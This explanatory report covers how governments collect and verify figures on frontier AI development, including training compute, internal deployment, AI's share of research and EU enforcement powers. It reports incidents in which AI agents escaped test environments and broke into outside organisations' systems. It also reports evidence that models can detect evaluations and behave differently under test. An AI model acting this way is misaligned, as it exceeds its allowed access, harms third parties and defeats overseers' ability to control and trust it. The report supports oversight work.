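# Collecting and verifying data on AI development for regulators and the public

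## Why regulators lack information about AI development

Governments that regulate artificial intelligence (AI) need to know how much computing power and what data companies used to build a system, what the system can do, who uses it, and what has gone wrong. A few companies hold most of this information. Officials get it when a company chooses to publish it, when a law requires the company to report it, or when an outsider estimates it. The quality of the information varies greatly across these three sources.

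Regulators in Europe and several American states may now have to determine whether a company has trained a model above the legal threshold and is using it internally. The information they would need is in different places.

| Fact | Who holds it | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Which chips ran the training, and for how long | The developer, and the cloud provider if the developer rents its chips | Published papers and rough estimates |
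| What data the model learned from | The developer | Usually little |
| What the model can do | The developer | Published test results; after release, anyone can test it |
| Whether employees use it, for what, and with which permissions | The developer | Almost nothing |

Regulators may find it easier to get information about AI development when developers rent their chips. Cloud firms typically already collect a good deal of high-level data on their customers and workloads, according to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025), a catalogue of technical tools that regulators still lack. When a developer trains in its own data centres, no outside company keeps such records.

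### Training, compute and internal deployment

The AI models discussed here are general-purpose, meaning that one model can write text and code, answer questions and operate software. Frontier models are the most capable of these, and frontier developers are the companies that train them, though the exact thresholds differ from law to law.

An AI model is a very large network of adjustable numbers called weights. In training, software repeatedly runs examples through the network and adjusts the weights to reduce errors in its output. The main stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts published in February 2026. Post-training then refines the model for particular uses. The public usually uses a system built around one or more models. ChatGPT,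 for example, combines several models with a chat interface and web access, so a regulator cannot tell from the product's name which model to ask about.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. (Engineers use nearly the same abbreviation for a chip's speed in operations per second, so the two are often confused.) Mills (2026), in *AI Regulation Draws Fire From EU AI Act Rules*, gives the European Union's threshold as 10^25 FLOP, or ten trillion trillion operations. A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second would need about 317 years to reach it. Ten thousand such chips would need under twelve days at full speed, and somewhat longer in practice because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. A developer can easily calculate its own total from its chip records, or from the size of the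 model and the amount of training data, but outsiders have to guess at these inputs.

Internal deployment is harder to identify. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines it as making a system available only within the organisation that built it. Unlike a tool still under development, the system already does useful work. It may differ considerably from the version that customers eventually get. Companies often run "helpful-only" models internally, which comply with any request, and may let them change experimental code or launch training runs. A model can gradually go from an experiment to an everyday tool with no single deployment date, so even an honest developer may find it hard to say whether or when it was deployed.

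When a company releases a model publicly, users complain, researchers run tests and competitors look for weaknesses, which produces evidence the company does not fully control. Internal use produces no such evidence. Kwon and Casper point out that this makes the regulator's problem circular. To show that a company falls under the law, officials need to know its training compute and how it uses its models, but they often cannot compel it to disclose those facts until they have shown that the law applies. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that frontier developers must register with New York by 1 January 2027. The register gives officials a list of companies, but not of the models they use internally. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where American inspectors work on site with live access to monitoring data.

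AI companies sometimes keep information secret in good faith. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that they withhold details of their training data to protect intellectual property and keep models secure, but warns that this can also hide the use of unlicensed material. Outside scientists can't simply repeat the work, as they might in another field, because developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

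### Reported, estimated and verified figures

A self-reported figure comes from the developer it describes, and nobody outside the company has checked it. For example, Kwon and Casper cite a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI generated about 90% of the company's code. That figure may well have been right, but Anthropic decided what counted as "code" and "generated", and readers had no way to repeat the count.

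Outside estimates are made by people without access to a company's records. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates what leading models cost to train, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* relies on such work when it says that development costs have grown roughly 3.5 times a year since 2020. These estimates are good for tracking trends but much less good for deciding whether a particular company has crossed a specific threshold.

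Suppose a developer reports using 8 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the European threshold. An outside researcher estimates 1.5 × 10^25 from the model's probable size but could be off by a factor of three either way, so the true value could be anywhere from 5 × 10^24 to 4.5 × 10^25. The reported figure is within that range, so the estimate is consistent with the report but doesn't confirm that the model is under the threshold. If the developer had reported 10^24, the mismatch would have been a good reason to open an inquiry.

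A figure is verified when someone has checked it against evidence that the developer reporting it does not fully control, such as a cloud provider's log of chip-hours. Filing a figure with a government does not verify it, even under threat of a fine. California and New York both require large frontier developers to submit confidential quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Kwon and Casper found nothing in either statute that would let officials check those summaries against what the companies do.

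### The 2021 proposal for government monitoring

Jess Whittlestone, then at the University of Cambridge, and Jack Clark, then at the AI company Anthropic, proposed a remedy in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), before any of these laws existed. They observed that governments used inflation figures to steer the economy and traffic counts to plan roads, but learned about AI mostly by consulting experts from time to time, which was too slow.

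Whittlestone and Clark define measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something. Even a rough number qualifies if it leaves an official less unsure, but no number is useful, however precise, if it is irrelevant to what the official needs to know. Monitoring is measurement repeated over time to show changes. They illustrate the difference with facial recognition. In 2018 a research project called Gender Shades found that commercial systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types, and the following year a US standards agency tested more than a hundred systems and found significant disparities. Both were periodic audits. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to produce such results continuously, and also to track research papers, test scores and the use of computing power.

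They also argued that government should set the objectives and own the core infrastructure (the combined datasets, search tools and indexes), although contractors and universities could do much of the work. Otherwise the results might not fit the decisions officials had to make, and the civil service would never acquire people who understood the technology. They most feared a measurement office with no connection to policymakers, so they suggested starting with small pilot projects, each tied to an existing need in some department.

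Whittlestone and Clark predicted that if governments did nothing, companies would take advantage of knowing more than governments to deploy technology with harmful side effects that governments had no tools to address. This difference in knowledge would widen until some deployment took policymakers by surprise and led to hurried, ill-informed laws. Private interests would also fund their own measurement schemes, designed around commercial needs.

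The prediction that regulators would lack information has held up best. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers know what data they used, what safety problems arose in development and how their models performed on internal tests, while policymakers often know none of this. The leading companies also have internal systems more capable than anything they sell. The prediction of commercial capture looks weaker, since the report's cost estimates come from Epoch AI, which it describes as independent. Some governments did act, however, so the predictions were not cleanly tested.

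Whittlestone and Clark proposed only modest government access to companies. In a footnote, they say that governments would look at what is commercially available and would not seek more than "a standard customer could expect to get", though elsewhere they allow for confidential sharing about security threats. Testers can evaluate facial recognition this way because they can buy the product, but they cannot evaluate a model that the company has not put on sale.

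In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Google then disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). All of these incidents happened in testing, where a government acting as an ordinary customer would not have seen them.

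Later laws give outsiders access to much more than a customer can see. In addition to the quarterly summaries in California and New York, the European Union has had the power to demand access to frontier models since 2 August 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. California has since passed a law creating a framework for independent organisations to test models before release, which Albergotti (2026), in *US needs nimble approach to technological governance*, expects to become outdated almost immediately. The EU first used its power soon afterwards, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) broke the story in October. The Commission's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information after finding the documents they had volunteered about the summer's incidents insufficient,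 according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Lawyers dispute whether the EU's AI Act covers such incidents. The office knew what to ask about only because the incidents were already public.

### The evidence dilemma

Governments deciding when to regulate AI face what is usually called the evidence dilemma. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quotes an early statement of it from the International Scientific Report on AI: measures taken on thin evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary, while waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared, or make it too late to prevent the harm if capabilities jump. The dilemma is worse because the best systems improve noticeably from month to month, while a major law typically takes years.

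In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) distrust calls to wait for more evidence before regulating AI. They note that defenders of the tobacco industry around 1965 and of fossil fuels around 1985 also asked for more evidence, which served to delay regulation. They conclude that anyone who wants evidence-based policy should first want rules that produce evidence.

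The best argument for reporting duties is that they commit a government to much less than a ban or a licensing scheme does, and they make its next decision better informed. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) interpret California's law, SB 53, as an arrangement in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies gain the power to verify the companies' claims. Judging by Kwon and Casper's reading of the statute, the companies' part of this arrangement looks further along than public verification. Singer and colleagues also say that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

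Reporting duties do not fully escape the dilemma, because someone has to decide early on what to count. Thresholds based on training compute, for example, miss the considerable gains developers have recently made by letting models compute for longer while answering, since this adds nothing to the training total. Even full access to developers' documents would leave regulators uncertain about how a model will behave, because developers cannot always predict what a new model will do, and their tests before release often fail to predict how it behaves in real use.

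### From a question to a working system

Reuel and colleagues distinguish four capacities that people often group together as "oversight". Assessment is the ability to evaluate what an AI system does and how it affects society. Access is the ability to interact with the system, including its internal workings, and to obtain the relevant data. Verification is the ability to check claims about how a developer built a system, how it behaves and how safe it is. Ecosystem monitoring is the ability to track how the AI field as a whole develops and what effects it has.

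Ecosystem monitoring might show that the company in the opening question has enough chips to have crossed the threshold. Access would provide its training logs and records of internal use. Verification would check those logs against evidence the company did not produce. Only assessment would show whether the model can do anything dangerous, and that risk is presumably why the threshold exists.

A regulator may receive a complete set of logs but be unable to tell whether they are genuine, or test a model thoroughly without learning that the company already uses a stronger one internally. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) address the second problem in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, which asks developers to disclose each internal model's capabilities, uses, safety measures and who governs it, either publicly or in private reports to regulators.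 Much of the technology for checking such disclosures remains speculative. Reuel and colleagues list verifying computing workloads and training data among their open problems, and they warn that hardware built to monitor large training runs could also be used to spy on people using the same chips for legitimate purposes.

An office that has to do this work faces four practical questions. Who has the legal power to collect the figures and the staff to understand them? How often should developers report, given that a model can change substantially between reports? How much of what a company reports can outsiders check? What form makes the figures useful to the officials making decisions and to the public?

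## Deciding which figures to collect and how to define them

A regulator that asks developers for their "compute" or "AI-written code" without defining these terms will receive numbers it cannot compare. Before asking, it has to work out which decisions it expects to make, choose quantities that would inform them, and write definitions that different companies would apply in the same way.

Casper and colleagues want rules that produce evidence, and they offer a starting list of 15 policy objectives. Nine would require developers to document something. Developers would register frontier models, whether or not they plan to release them, and record basic facts such as a model's scale and intended uses. They would assess its risks and have an outsider do the same. They would also describe their security, compute, shutdown procedures, monitoring after release and plans for reducing risks. The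 other six cover government AI institutes, access to the documents, the power of courts to compare one developer's documents with another's, labels on AI-generated content, whistleblower protection and incident reports.

Casper and colleagues want to know how developers use compute, who provides it and where the chips are. When they compared seven jurisdictions in February 2025, none had fully adopted this objective. The European Union had partly adopted it, and the United States had only a proposal.

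Most items on the list are documents rather than numbers. The list does not name training data, energy or AI's own part in research, though a regulator may well want figures for those too.

| Figure | Decision it serves | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Which developers and models a law covers | Efficiency gains, and computing done while the model answers |
| Compute allocation | Whether a developer is speeding up, or keeping a promise about safety work | Quality of the work, and research that needs few chips |
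| Training data | Copyright and privacy enforcement | What the model learned from the data |
| Test results | Whether a model needs extra safeguards | Behaviour outside the test |
| Internal deployment | Whether duties begin before public release | What the model is allowed to do inside the company |
| Share of research done by AI | Whether development may outrun the rules | Whether research as a whole got faster |
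| Energy use | Grid planning, local permits and taxes | What the chips were doing |

### Calculating training compute

Training compute is an easy way to decide which developers a law covers. Casper and colleagues accept that it can be a poor proxy for risk, but they think this hardly matters for duties to register or report, where a mistake leads to some unnecessary paperwork. A law that used the same threshold to restrict releases would need a much more careful analysis. They also suspect that governments have no better option until they have agencies that can evaluate models well.

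For a dense model, meaning one that uses all its weights on every piece of text, engineers use this approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are essentially the weights, and a token is a fragment of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. Running one token through the network takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more, which gives the factor of 6. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, training takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, or 3.6 times the European threshold.

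Unlike a dense model, a mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only part of the network, so the developer should enter only the number of parameters active for each token. If the model above used 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters at a time, the estimate would fall to 3.6 × 10^24, well under the threshold. A regulator that asks only for the number of parameters could therefore get an estimate ten times too high.

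Developers can also start from the hardware:

training compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. Suppose 20,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, run for 4.5 million seconds (about 52 days) at 40% utilisation. They also perform 3.6 × 10^25 operations. At 30% utilisation they would perform 2.7 × 10^25. Chips typically have a higher peak speed when they calculate with shorter, less precise numbers, so the definition has to specify which peak to use. An inspector who has the hardware records can compare the results of the two methods.

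Neither formula specifies which computation to include in the total. The recitals of the EU's AI Act, which explain the law's purpose, include computation meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training material produced by a model). Including all of these can put a model over the threshold. Suppose the developer who reported 8 × 10^24 FLOP counted only pre-training. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so having a 400-billion-parameter model write 1.5 trillion tokens adds 1.2 × 10^24. If post-training adds another 10^24, the total is 1.02 × 10^25, which is over the threshold.

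The rule also has to specify who must report when a company modifies a model that another company trained. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another uses 2 × 10^24 FLOP to modify it, the combined total exceeds the reporting threshold, although neither company did so alone.

It also has to set a tolerance, since both formulas give approximations. If a regulator accepted errors of up to 30% of the reported figure, the true figure behind a report of 8 × 10^24 could be as high as 1.04 × 10^25. With a tolerance of 10%, it could be at most 8.8 × 10^24, which is below the 10^25 threshold. In Europe, developers near the threshold have to consult the European Commission's guidelines for the working rules on modification and accuracy.

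Even an accurate count of training compute captures only part of what makes a system capable. *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026), from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, attributes the abilities of today's systems to a combination of the model, the compute and the scaffolding, which is the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. The letter recommends choosing developers for review instead of individual models, which also spares officials from arguing over whether a modified model is a new one.

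### Dividing up the compute

A government that wanted to know whether developers were keeping to an agreed slowdown would probably look first at compute allocation, because it shows what a company is doing now, while a training total describes one model, usually after the fact. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, lists compute allocation as one of three things for the public to track, along with AI's part in research and the oversight of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools).

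In a sample week in July, about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work, according to a Reuters story on KSL, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The share was 12% for research that AI carried out itself. Anthropic called these figures conservative because it had counted work serving both safety and capability as capability work. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic also cautioned that the share of compute does not directly measure effort, because safety research usually needs fewer chips than training a frontier model.

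The share of computing power used for safety depends on the denominator as much as on the definition of safety. Suppose a developer uses 40% of its chips to serve customers and 60% for research and training, and safety work uses 6% of the research and training chips. The developer could truthfully report 6% of research and training or 3.6% of all chips. A single week is also a poor sample. If safety researchers use the same number of chips all year but a large training run doubles the total for research and training, their share of that total halves.

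A usable definition would separate at least experiments, large training runs, safety work and serving customers, and set one rule for counting work that fits two categories. It would also cover a period long enough to include both training runs and the gaps between them. The figure would still not show whether the safety work was any good.

### Training data, tests, internal use and energy

The number of tokens in the training data, which developers need anyway to calculate compute, is nearly useless for enforcing copyright or privacy law. Officials enforcing those laws need to know where the material came from and on what terms the developer obtained it. A better report would list the main sources, give token counts before and after filtering, state how often the developer repeated each source, and separate out synthetic material. These details would also help officials interpret test results,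 because a model trained on the test questions will score higher than its abilities justify.

Test results come closest to what a safety regulator wants to know, but they are easy to misread. A systematic study cited by Casper and colleagues found that many tests for harmlessness mostly reflected a model's general capabilities, so a higher "safety" score may just mean that the model is more capable.

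Combining many tests into one number works better for tracking the pace of the field. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* uses such an index and reports that the best score grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scores about 154 on it, with an uncertainty range of roughly 152 to 158. But that score is of very little use to an official deciding whether a model could help someone attack a power station. The source of the scores matters too. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a forum post about Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, warns that a developer may optimise harder for its own internal tests, so that an index built on them comes out higher than an independent one.

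Tests also become less useful as AI systems approach the maximum score. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test on which AI systems reproduced about 20% of published research results in 2024 and had reached the ceiling fifteen months later. A regulator should therefore ask whether a test can still distinguish a stronger model from a weaker one. It should also ask for the model version, the scaffolding, the number of attempts and the computing allowed per question along with each score.

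An older approach used only public material. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) proposed combining counts of research papers with benchmark scores, and tried this on re-identification, speaker recognition and image synthesis. The approach works for fields in which researchers publish, but developers have become much more selective about what they disclose.

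Internal deployment often has no clear starting date, so a regulator has to set one by rule, such as the first day employees outside the team that trained the model use it for their own work. Officials also need to count agents, because the number of human users is not very informative when agents account for most of the use. Reuters reports that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. An agent that can only read documents adds as much to that total as one that can launch training runs, so officials need the count broken down by permissions.

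Figures on energy use are mostly useful to officials other than AI regulators. *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), from Senator Warner's office, says data centres burden communities through higher energy demand, water consumption and strain on local infrastructure, and it proposes a disclosure bill. Electricity use is the right figure for a grid planner or a town council to collect, but an AI regulator learns less from it, because a data centre may be using the power to train a frontier model or to answer customers' questions.

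### Measuring AI's part in AI research

If AI systems do more of the work of building their successors, development could become too fast for laws and safety tests to keep up. Officials would like to know how far this has gone. *When AI builds itself* concedes that public benchmarks cannot show this, because they test what a model can do, not how much faster a company works with it. Officials therefore need evidence from inside the companies.

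Anthropic has published more of it than most, and its figures for 2026 show how hard it is to choose the right measure.

The simplest figure is the share of code written by AI. In June 2026, Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025, according to the news site gentic.news. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gave the same number, while The Decoder put "over 90%" in its headline, apparently about the same Anthropic report. The share measures how much of the code Claude wrote, but not who decided what to build or whether the code was worth writing.

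The June figure for code per engineer, which measures volume, was eight times the quarterly level of the 2021–2025 period. If output rose that much and Claude wrote exactly 80% of the code, engineers would have been writing 1.6 times as much by hand as before, which seems odd. If Claude wrote 87.5%, they would have been writing the same amount. Using these figures requires Claude's exact share, the base period, and a rule for counting code that a person edited after Claude wrote it.

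Neither number measures productivity. A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, includes a guess that engineers whose code was 90% AI-written would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of low-value code. Other parts of the job also limit the gain. The Next Web reports that human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic, an instance of Amdahl's law, in which speeding up one step exposes the next slowest one. If writing code takes 40% of an engineer's time and becomes eight times faster, the whole job takes 0.6 + 0.05 = 0.65 of the time it used to, so the engineer is about 1.5 times as fast.

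In September Anthropic published a more ambitious measure, the share of research and development that Claude "leads". It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works alone. The AI collaborates at AL3 and leads at AL4, where a person sets a high-level goal, supervises and makes the final decisions while the AI does most of the work. *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品*, by the Chinese business journalist 吕 (2026), gives Anthropic's example. A data pipeline fails overnight, and an engineer gives Claude the report and tells it to fix the problem. Claude reads the logs, finds the cause, writes and tests a repair, reruns the pipeline and writes up what it did.

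To get the figure, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July 2026, and sorted them into 542 groups of varying detail. According to IT之家, Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model then assigned the levels. By August Claude led 26% of the work and at least collaborated on more than 90%, but it did none of the work entirely alone. The two Chinese reports put the share Claude led in February at under 1%, while Reuters gives 1% for March.

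This is closer to what a regulator wants, but the result depends heavily on where the rater draws the line between two levels. At least 64% of the work was rated AL3. If a slightly more generous rater had moved a tenth of that up a level, the headline figure would have been about 32% instead of 26%. According to 吕, Anthropic admits that the boundary between collaborating and leading is subjective, and that comparing companies would require common methods and outside verification. Having Claude grade Claude also adds a bias of unknown size and direction. The steep rise since February may be real, but a threshold measure can also jump when many tasks reach the threshold at about the same time.

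A commenter on Redwood Research's blog raised a deeper objection to any measure of the "fraction of work done by AI", which is that AI changes what work a company does. A team might use AI to run a thousand minor experiments that nobody would have bothered with before. AI's share of the work would then rise a lot, while research progress would perhaps increase only a little.

Officials might prefer to ask companies directly how much faster their research is going. Companies often answer with staff surveys, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes how hard it is to get calibrated answers from them. Even a correct productivity figure has to be converted into a rate of progress, and people disagree widely about how. Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times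 the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that a roughly fivefold gain would be enough, if staff got through each successive step that much faster. A company that accurately reported a fourfold gain would therefore be close to doubling its progress by Redwood's estimate, but far from it by Anthropic's. METR later used inside access to study the speed-up itself, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes as most informative.

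A regulator should collect several of these figures and treat none of them as a measure of the speed of AI progress. Code share is the least useful because it is already so high that it can hardly rise further.

### The proposal to make disclosure compulsory

Anthropic publishes these figures by choice and could stop. In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a framework that would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, 2026). In August, the group had set out a detailed plan for such disclosure in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026).

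The August plan covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and that spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year. It borrows from the reports that listed American companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Developers would file every quarter, and also within four business days of discovering a material change in how far they had automated their research. Congress would write four broad categories of disclosure into the statute and leave the measurement rules to the regulator, so that the scheme could still work if companies changed how they build AI.

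Under the plan, companies would base their filings on measures that an examiner can audit, such as the share of compute devoted to autonomous work in each category. Their own estimates, such as the number of researcher-hours that AI replaced, would only supplement these measures. Companies would also report how much of the AI's output people review, and whether reviewers have the time, information and power to intervene. Such a filing might include figures like Anthropic's. Its monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and about 50 of them, or one in 2,000, reach a human reviewer. That ratio could mean that the automatic filters work well or that too few people are reviewing transcripts.

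Americans for Responsible Innovation gives three reasons for treating automated research differently from other risks. First, it can accelerate all the others. Second, human oversight shrinks as automation grows, so reporting is easier to establish early. Third, researchers still disagree over whether automation will produce runaway acceleration or stall, and the companies that hold the evidence have reason to keep it private. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report on an expert workshop, also treats the question as open and tries to identify evidence that would help settle it.

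Preferring auditable measures is sensible, but someone still has to define which work is "autonomous". Suppose an agent spends a few minutes choosing an experiment and then launches a training run that occupies a thousand chips for a week. The share of compute attributed to autonomous work will be enormous if the training run counts, but tiny if only the agent's own thinking does. A regulator would need to write a rule for such cases before the first filing.

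The filings would be confidential, with public summaries only for the safety, evaluation and oversight category. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* instead generally favours public disclosure because it would help outside scientists as well as officials, though it accepts that some sensitive information should go only to the government. Confidentiality probably gets regulators more candid detail, but it also prevents anyone outside government from noticing a bad definition.

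### When a measure becomes a target

Any of these figures can become less reliable once decisions depend on it. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed, in the context of monetary policy, that people who know how they are being assessed start to pursue the measure instead of what it stands for. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser et al., 2026) calls this the measurement trap and gives the example of Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that detected an emissions test and changed how the car ran until the test was over.

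If a rule applies to training runs above 10^25 FLOP, a developer has an incentive to stop a run at 9.9 × 10^24, or to move work into categories the rule does not count. If a law rewards spending on safety, companies can relabel ordinary reliability work as safety work. A developer that wants to appear less automated can have an employee click "approve" on each task, so that AI-led work is recorded as collaboration. A developer that wants to impress investors has an incentive to overstate its automation, so officials cannot assume that the errors all run in the same direction.

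Gasser and co-authors argue that AI makes the trap worse because the models themselves adapt. They cite evidence that frontier models can recognise when they are being evaluated, and sometimes for what purpose, so a model could behave differently during a test without an engineer writing the equivalent of Volkswagen's software. Test questions also leak into training data. OpenAI disclosed that several standard tests had accidentally entered GPT-4's training set, and later gains on public tests became harder to interpret.

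They go too far, though, in treating decay as equally inevitable for every measure. A model can learn to behave well in a test, but it can't change last year's electricity bill. Figures based on physical records decay mainly when the company changes what it counts, and officials can detect that by inspecting the records. Officials should be much more suspicious of test scores and ratings by AI models.

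Gasser and co-authors recommend that regulators regularly examine their measures as well as the results. Regulators should use several measures that constrain one another instead of a single score. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology does this when it divides the monitoring of deployed AI into six categories, from security to large-scale impacts. Regulators should also learn from how measures deteriorate. If scores suddenly reach the maximum, all the leading systems start to score alike, or test gains no longer match results in real use, officials should investigate what has happened to the measure before they replace it. Each major evaluation framework should also carry a sunset clause, so that it lapses unless someone shows that it still works.

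The most practical safeguard against gaming these figures is to pair measures that are hard to manipulate by the same method. A developer could reduce its share of AI-led research by adding nominal human approvals, but the time each reviewer spends per task would then fall. A company that relabelled reliability work as safety would have to explain why its safety compute rose while its number of safety researchers stayed the same.

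Frequent revision has its own drawback, because figures collected under different definitions can't be compared directly. If Anthropic's share of AI-led research rose from 26% to 40% in the same quarter that the rating rules changed, nobody could tell how much of the rise was real. Regulators can avoid this by requiring figures under both the old and the new definitions for at least two reporting periods after any change.

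## Who has the legal power and the staff to collect

Once a regulator has defined the figures it wants, it needs the legal power to obtain them and staff who can understand them. The European Union can demand documents. The American states mostly receive what their laws require companies to send, while the American and British testing institutes work only with companies that agree to cooperate.

| Collector | Whom it covers | What it may demand | Penalty for refusing or misleading, where known | Staff and budget, where known |
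|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most advanced | Documents, and other information it needs to judge compliance | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Over 140 staff, over 40 of them in the AI safety unit; €46.5 million (2025 figure) |
| California Office of Emergency Services (CalOES) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | Incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use | Up to $1 million per violation | — |
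| New York's DIGIT office, under the RAISE Act | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Registration, incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | $55 million for a research centre that will assist it |
| Illinois, under SB 315 (from 2027) | Frontier developers | Similar to California, plus independent audits | — | — |
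| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Developers that agree to take part | Whatever the agreement allows | None | — |
| UK AI Security Institute | Developers that agree to take part | Whatever the agreement allows | None | £100 million at its start |
| China's filing system | Companies offering generative AI to the public in mainland China | A security assessment, a filing, and explanations of training data | Loss of the filing; fines up to 100,000 yuan (2022 rules) | — |

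China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI require a company whose public service could sway public opinion to pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the internet regulator as a condition of doing business. Officials can also require the company to explain the source, size and types of its training data. The maximum fine for a false filing is only about $14,000, but a company that loses its filing could lose its market. The measures exempt systems that a company does not offer to the public, so regulators learn little from them about internal deployment.

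Most other governments have to deal with models built abroad by companies they can neither license nor tax. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) catalogued the rules of twenty such jurisdictions, counting the EU as one. Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Almost none of the bodies set up to evaluate models had the power to act on their findings, and no jurisdiction in the sample outside the EU imposed a binding evaluation duty on developers.

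### The EU's power to demand documents

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model for the documentation the Act requires it to keep, and for any other information the Commission needs to assess whether the provider complies. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, each request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline and the fines for a wrong or incomplete answer. A provider's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible for what they supply. The Scientific Panel, 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office, can ask the Commission to send a request.

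The link to compliance limits this power. The office can clearly ask how much compute went into a model, since a provider's duties depend on it. Asking how a company divides its chips between research and customers, or how much of its research is done by AI, would probably be harder to justify, because no threshold in the Act depends on either figure.

The European Commission's *Article 101* page, which carries the consolidated text, gives a maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for ignoring a request for information or answering it with "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". The same maximum applies to breaking the Act's other rules for these models. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, gives a lower maximum of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for failing to comply with a request. That lower tier is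 in Article 99, not Article 101. Article 99, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XII*, applies it to companies that mislead national authorities or notified bodies, the organisations that certify high-risk products. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine would be €300 million at 3% and €100 million at 1%.

Those fines are maximums. Before it can fine a company, the Commission has to show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, send it preliminary findings and hear its reply. When it sets the amount, the Commission has to weigh how serious the infringement was and how long it lasted. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

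The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says the AI Office's first tool of choice is technical dialogue with providers, with formal powers in reserve. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the powers took effect, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, adds that companies with the most advanced models received extra questions about their duties on systemic risk. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, puts the number of recipients above 30 but dates the letters to 1 September. Mills may have confused the date of the announcement with the date the letters were sent, since Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines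 d'entreprises* (2026) reported the news that day.

According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, did not say which companies had received them. By November the Commission had gone back to OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail on the summer's incidents. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

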